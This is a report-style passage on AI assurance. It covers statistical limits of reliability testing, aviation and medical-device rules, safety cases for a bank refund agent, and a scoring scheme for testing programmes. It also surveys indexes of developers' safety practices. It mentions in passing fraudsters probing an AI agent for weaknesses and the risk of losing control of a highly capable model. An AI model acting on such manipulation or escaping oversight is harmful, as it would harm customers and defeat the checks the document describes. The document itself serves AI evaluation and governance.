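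The bank can readily test against its limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would take three million conversations, which the bank could only simulate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the test gets longer, more of the remaining doubt is about whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are right. Three million simulated conversations would prove little about fraud if the simulated customers did not lie convincingly.

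### Why aviation's solution is narrower for AI

Aviation and industrial safety avoid the problem by accepting evidence of careful work on software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, although it notes that these tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's approach as demanding a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method" because nobody can prove that a system achieves that probability. Some readers called this summary a caricature. Defenders of the approach have used the same mathematics to argue that the authorities were right not to ask for proof.

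Littlewood and Strigini explain in their 2011 article that finding and removing faults makes a program more likely to have no faults at all, but doesn't establish any particular failure rate, such as one in a billion. Evidence of this work is a reasonable basis for trusting a short program that locks thrust reversers, because such a program might be perfect. A language model that answers 97% of questions correctly is not perfect, so the same evidence can't justify trusting it on those grounds. SAE International and EUROCAE acknowledge this difference by treating safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and acceptable error.

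There is also less process evidence for a model. Reviewers can read the reverser program line by line and argue about each decision. For a model, they can review the data, the training procedure and the test results, but not the reasoning that the training produced. For now, aviation responds by keeping machine learning out of functions whose failure could kill people.

### How each industry is adapting its rules

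SAE International and EUROCAE set up their joint committee in 2019. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021) describes the gaps in existing standards. The first ballot on the committee's own standard ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and goes no higher than level C, the middle grade. It excludes security and human factors. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, should follow in June 2027.

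EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. Comments closed on 12 August.

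Under EASA's approach, a maker may not need to qualify an AI tool if people or other tools fully and independently verify its output, but should qualify it according to the risk if anyone relies on unchecked output in safety-related work. This distinction would suit many companies. The bank, for example, could use it to separate an agent that drafts refund decisions from one that sends the money.

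In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars. It extends existing rules on malfunctions and the limits of a design to AI components, with guidance on safety requirements, data sets and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, ranks below a full international standard. ISO uses it when an industry needs a specification before there is full consensus.

An AI that reads heart rhythms may improve if its maker retrains it on data from new patients, but reviewing every update could take longer than the training. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the maker release updates that stay within the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends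 to make, how it will retrain and test the device, what results the device must achieve, and what new risks might follow. Retraining the device to detect the same irregular rhythm with fewer false alarms might qualify, but using it to diagnose a different disease would not.

This may be the most useful sector rule for the bank, because its model supplier will keep releasing new versions. The plan depends on good tests, though, so the maker needs fresh test patients for each update.

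The US Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on testing AI gives advice on method but no universal pass mark, so each programme decides how much evidence is enough for its own weapon or vehicle.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Its author breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one, and writes down the assumptions. Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked software contractors for such cases. The US National Academies also recommended explicit claims backed by evidence, because even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its process for approving new software is adequate, and then compares the predictions with crash data.

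The bank's main claim might be that customers will receive fewer than one unverified payment in ten million refund conversations. Testing this directly would take 30 million conversations without a failure, or more than 270 years at 300 a day. A safety case could support it in two parts:

1. **The agent rarely sends an unverified instruction.** The evidence is the test of 3,000 conversations, which gives a rate below 1 in 1,000.
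2. **The payment service rejects nearly all such instructions.** The evidence is a test in which the service rejects 30,000 out of 30,000, which gives a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A computer can run this in minutes.

Multiplying the two limits gives one in ten million. Since each limit has 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence. The payment service is also ordinary software, so the bank can trace its requirements, measure its code coverage and have someone read every line. It rejects an unverified instruction however the fraudster words it, and no number of test conversations could establish that the agent would always do the same.

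The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently, but both rely on the identity service. If that service wrongly reports a customer as verified, the agent will send the instruction and the payment service will accept it. The case therefore needs a third part about the identity service. A reviewer can tell where to look for the missing part from a written argument like this, but not from a folder of good test results.

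### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may collect evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more critical. The bank could pay an outsider to write the opposing case and require its engineers to answer it.

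Littlewood and Strigini raise a more technical difficulty, which is that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally, and even a rigorous combination adds less confidence than one might expect. Suppose a company has used a method ten times and every product turned out to be reliable enough. Someone with no other information should estimate an 11 in 12 chance, or about 92%, that the eleventh will be too. That is useful support for a limit of 1 in 1,000 but almost worthless for one in a billion. They reply that an argument is still useful when it reveals how little confidence the evidence supports, because the authorities can then ask for a safer design, accept the risk openly or refuse permission.

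A long safety case also costs money and may impress readers who can't follow it. There is also little proof that safety cases prevent accidents. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the alternative, following the practices in software safety standards, works either. A five-page case would probably be enough for the bank.

### Is general-purpose AI too unlike an aircraft?

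Some of the best arguments against the comparison come from aviation's own methods. Engineers trust a new aircraft partly because it resembles the last one, and Littlewood and Strigini list small steps and simple designs among the main reasons for confidence in a product. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, often release much larger or differently trained models within months and discover afterwards what they can do. An aircraft has a defined job, whereas users keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model. AI systems also face fraudsters who search for weaknesses, unlike the physical forces that act on an aircraft. The joint aviation standard has taken seven years so far, longer than most of today's AI products have existed.

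The comparison could do harm, because if a developer calls a model "level A", customers may assume it has passed the checks required for an aircraft part with that grade. OpenAI's doubts about matching the rigour of aviation's safety cases also seem justified for risks such as losing control of a highly capable model.

These arguments are strong reasons not to copy aviation's numbers or certify a general-purpose model as safe for every use. They are much weaker reasons to reject grading, independence, records and incident reports, which don't depend on how the product works. The argument about rare failures also applies to AI, because it is based on counting trials. It is stricter for AI, because a model that changes every few months never accumulates a long record and an attacker's choices aren't random trials.

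The comparison is also closer for a particular system than for the model inside it. The refund agent has one job, a $200 limit and a payment service that can reject its instructions. If the bank removed those limits and let the agent move any sum for any reason, the bank would also remove most of what makes the agent testable.

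## Judging whether a programme meets the minimum

Board members, customers, auditors and regulators often have to judge a testing programme whose tests they can't repeat. They can still check whether it has the eight common components, from risk-based scope to the authority to stop a release, and whether anyone has acted on the results.

### What to ask for

A reviewer could proceed in this order:

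1. Write down what the system does and the worst harm it could cause, before reading the company's own account.
2. Ask for the documents in the table below.
3. Choose one serious risk and follow it through the test plan, the criteria, the results and the release decision, noting where the trail stops. The reviewer should make this choice, because the company would probably offer its best example.
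4. Ask for occasions when a test result changed what the company did.
5. Score each component separately.

Many of these documents correspond to actions that NIST suggests under its measure function. For example, NIST suggests recording which metrics the organisation considered but didn't use, who decided for or against a release, and how results in use differ from results before release. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the suggested actions by number.

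| Component | Document to ask for | What a good one shows | Sign of a weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based scope | The list of risks, including those the company won't measure | The worst harms get the most testing, and every gap has a reason | The list would fit any product |
| Justified methods | The test plan, with rejected methods | Why each test suits its risk | The team chose a benchmark before it had an objective |
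| Sound measurement | Full results and a sample of transcripts | Sample sizes, margins of error and differences from real use | A single percentage |
| Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | The criteria and their version history | A date before the first result, and a reason for the number | A limit just below the score |
| Independence and competence | The reporting lines, the testers' experience and any evaluator's contract | Testers who lose nothing by reporting a failure | The head of product can withhold the report |
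| Records | The complete record of one test | Enough detail for someone else to repeat it | Only the successful run survives |
| Monitoring and retesting | Results from real use and a log of changes | Named triggers, and the retests that followed | A promise to retest "as appropriate" |
| Authority to stop a release | Past release decisions, including refusals | A named person who can say no | Nothing but approvals |

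A regulator may be able to demand all of this, but a customer usually gets only what the contract provides and so should ask for it before signing.

A promise to retest "as appropriate" is too vague to break. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, offers firmer wording. A developer using it would run light tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, after each later phase of training, before giving new teams access, and before giving the model new tools. METR doesn't consider the template state-of-the-art, but an auditor could at least check whether those tests took place.

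Specific wording can still leave room for argument. Google's safety framework promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. While preparing *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the newsletter Model Republic asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Most outsiders would probably call a gain of 53 points material, but a company that looks only for new underlying models would not count it as a trigger. The reviewer should therefore ask who decides whether a trigger has occurred.

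### Missing, on paper, or used

A simple scale is enough to judge each component, with 0 meaning that it is missing, 1 that it exists on paper, and 2 that it has changed a decision. The bank's written limit on unverified payments scored 1 until version 4.1 of the agent failed the test and the bank held that version back, which raised the score to 2. OpenAI would score 2 for the authority to stop a release because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

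The reviewer should ask about a component before scoring it 0, because the company may be doing the work without writing it down. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this happening at the maker of a security-monitoring product. Most of the gaps were in the documentation. For instance, the protection existed, but nobody had approved the policy or indexed the evidence. The company gave each gap an owner, a due date and a condition for closing it, and any reviewer could do the same.

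A score of 1 isn't always a criticism either. A new programme, or one whose systems have deserved to pass, may have no changed decision to show. The reviewer can then ask for a drill, where someone plants a known fault in a test version to see whether the testers find it and the launch stops. A company can also delay a minor product for a week just to score a 2, so it is worth asking what the company gave up.

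### A scored example

A travel insurer has an AI system that reads claims for lost luggage and can pay up to $500 without a person's approval. Two days before the launch on 1 April, a board member receives five documents:

- **Risk register, 12 January.** The insurer ranks 14 risks, with forged receipts first. It matches 11 of them to tests, with a reason for each choice, and explains why it won't measure the other three.
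- **Test report, 9 March.** The system made the same decision as staff on 1,410 of 1,500 past claims chosen at random. That is 94%, with a margin of about 1.2 points. The product team ran the test and didn't record the model version.
- **Release standard, 11 March.** The system must agree with staff on at least 93% of claims.
- **Outside evaluation, 20 March.** A firm experienced in insurance fraud submitted 200 claims with forged receipts, and the system paid 38 of them. The head of product chose the firm and agreed a fixed fee.
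- **Release committee minutes, 27 March.** Because of the forged receipts, the committee cut the automatic payment limit to $100. It kept the launch date.

| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based scope | 2 | The insurer ranked forged receipts first and paid for a separate test of them |
| Justified methods | 1 | The register gives reasons, but nobody explains why past staff decisions, which may be wrong, are the standard |
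| Sound measurement | 1 | The sample is large and random, but nobody examined the 90 disagreements |
| Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | 0 | The insurer wrote the standard two days after the results |
| Independence and competence | 2 | A qualified outsider reported a bad result, and the insurer acted on it |
| Records | 1 | Without a version number, nobody can confirm that the insurer is launching the system it tested |
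| Monitoring and retesting | 0 | The file contains no plan, and the insurer has none when asked |
| Authority to stop a release | 1 or 2 | Reasonable reviewers would differ |

The standard rates 0 as a criterion fixed in advance, even though it is signed and precise. Its 93% threshold is just below the test result, and the result doesn't clearly meet it because the margin of error extends down to 92.8%. An email from February proposing 93% would raise the rating to 1.

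The score of 2 for independence is generous, since the head of product shouldn't choose the evaluator. But the firm reported that its client's system paid 19% of forged claims, so the firm is evidently not protecting the client.

Reviewers could disagree about the release committee. One might give it a 2 because it changed the product in response to a test and cut the possible loss on each forged claim by four-fifths. Another might give it a 1 because the launch date never moved, the system is no better at spotting forgeries, and a fraudster can submit five claims of $100 each. The lower score seems safer, since nothing in the file shows that the committee could have refused the launch. An earlier refusal, or a rule that the system stays off until the chief risk officer signs, would help settle whether it had that power.

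The scores add up to 8 or 9 out of 16, but the total isn't much use, because an insurer with a 1 in every row would also get 8 and have no component missing. The programme doesn't meet the minimum because it has two zeros. The insurer should postpone the launch, write a monitoring plan, set new criteria that include a limit on forged claims, and test the system again on fresh claims.

### What outsiders know about AI developers

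The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest regular comparison of AI developers. Its fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the evidence, which the institute collected up to 3 June. Two indicators correspond closely to parts of the EU code. One covers how developers draw out a model's abilities in dangerous-capability tests, and the other covers whether outsiders test the model before release.

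| Company | Elicitation methods disclosed | Outside testers named | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several | UK AI Security Institute | C+ |
| OpenAI | Several | Five organisations, including two government institutes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Several | Three organisations | C+ |
| Meta | Several | Eight organisations | D+ |
| xAI | Only the use of versions without safeguards | None | D- |
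| Z.ai | None | None; the company says it commissioned no such testing | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral | None | None | F |

The number of testers is a poor measure of how much they could do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access, less than the 20 business days the EU code suggests. OpenAI's outside tests finished after many employees had begun using the model, while Meta's finished before. (The index's summary lists only OpenAI as disclosing this timing, but its detailed table also includes Meta's answer.) None of the nine companies reported a trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, or an independent review of its own safety evaluations. METR's November reviews of Anthropic came too late to be counted. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to have yearly outside audits of their compliance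 from 2028.

Disclosure of elicitation methods has improved since the previous edition, when the Future of Life Institute found it at three of eight companies. External testing appears to have declined, from five of eight companies to four of nine. But xAI's earlier entry came from its survey response, and it didn't respond this time, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped the testing or only stopped reporting it.

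The main limit of all such studies is that they rely on what companies publish or choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute showed them the relevant parts of the EU code and state laws as background, not as grading criteria, so a C+ doesn't show whether a company complies with them.

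*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on their published frameworks alone. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven companies got zero for internal audit, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores.

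The study measures what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code but leave a proper matching to future work.

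Some 2026 projects apply official rules more directly but don't grade testing programmes. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts benchmark results by the risks listed in the EU code, so it compares models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 itself and concludes that the law provides disclosure of intent where verified compliance is needed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks.

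Developers also change the commitments they publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. About 64% of the material changes weren't clearly disclosed in the developer's own account of the revision, and about 30% weren't mentioned even vaguely. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and its maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, but no second person coded the texts independently. A reviewer can catch unannounced changes by comparing the old and new versions instead of relying on the company's summary.

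Together, these studies are good evidence that outsiders can't confirm whether most developers meet the minimum, but weaker evidence about how much testing developers do.

### When the baseline becomes a form

A company given a list of eight components may be tempted to fill in eight documents, and it could do so from bought templates in a weekend without testing anything properly. Marks, who has spent much of his career on technology risk assessments, warns that an organisation can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. People start to treat the questions as boxes to tick, and managers who see a pass assume that someone has dealt with the danger.

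Even a form can make a gap visible. *MERCI Cards* (2026) reports a small test of an AI system that writes reports on statistical results. The system's average score was 0.92. The paper's framework requires a minimum score for each quality, set in advance, but the researchers recorded that they had set none. With a minimum of 0.80 for each, the system would have failed on comparing methods and on stating limitations. The researchers recorded no release.

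These researchers were candid about their own framework. A company with a launch to protect might leave the entry blank, but a reviewer can see that too. At the insurer, two dates were enough to show that the standard was set after the results. Someone could have falsified a date, but lying in writing is a bigger and riskier step than letting a standard slip.

This reply holds only if somebody reads the records and can act on them. Marks's worry is therefore most serious for voluntary frameworks that no outsider checks. It is also a good reason to score a completed document as 1 and give a 2 only when there is evidence that the document made a difference.

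### Testing at a small company that buys its AI

A veterinary practice with eight employees buys a chat assistant to book appointments. The practice needs to test how the assistant responds when someone writes that their dog has eaten rat poison, because it might offer an appointment days away when the dog needs emergency care. The developer is responsible for testing whether the underlying model can help with cyberattacks.

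One of the vets writes 60 messages about emergencies, worded as a worried owner would write them, and 40 routine ones. Before the test, the practice decides that the assistant must give the emergency phone number in reply to every emergency message. A receptionist who had no part in choosing the product sends the messages and marks the replies. The test takes about a day, and a spreadsheet with the date, settings, messages and replies is enough of a record.

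If the assistant handles all 60 emergencies correctly, the practice can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than about 5% of messages like these. With 20 emergencies a month, that could still mean one mistake a month. Reducing the limit to 0.5% would take about 600 messages, which is a lot of work for a vet. The practice can reduce the risk with less work by displaying the emergency number permanently above the chat window and letting the assistant book only check-ups and vaccinations. The number is then visible whatever the assistant writes, and anyone can check that in a minute.

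The practice should ask its supplier which version it tested, for what use, and whether it will announce changes to the model. If the supplier won't announce changes, the practice can resend the 100 messages every month. Someone should also read 20 real conversations a month, and everyone at the front desk should know how to switch the assistant off and be allowed to do so.

The amount of testing should depend more on the possible harm than on the size of the company. A recruitment agency with five employees that lets AI reject thousands of job applicants needs far more testing than the veterinary practice, and more than a multinational that uses AI to suggest meeting times. If the agency can't afford that testing, its staff can make the decisions instead.
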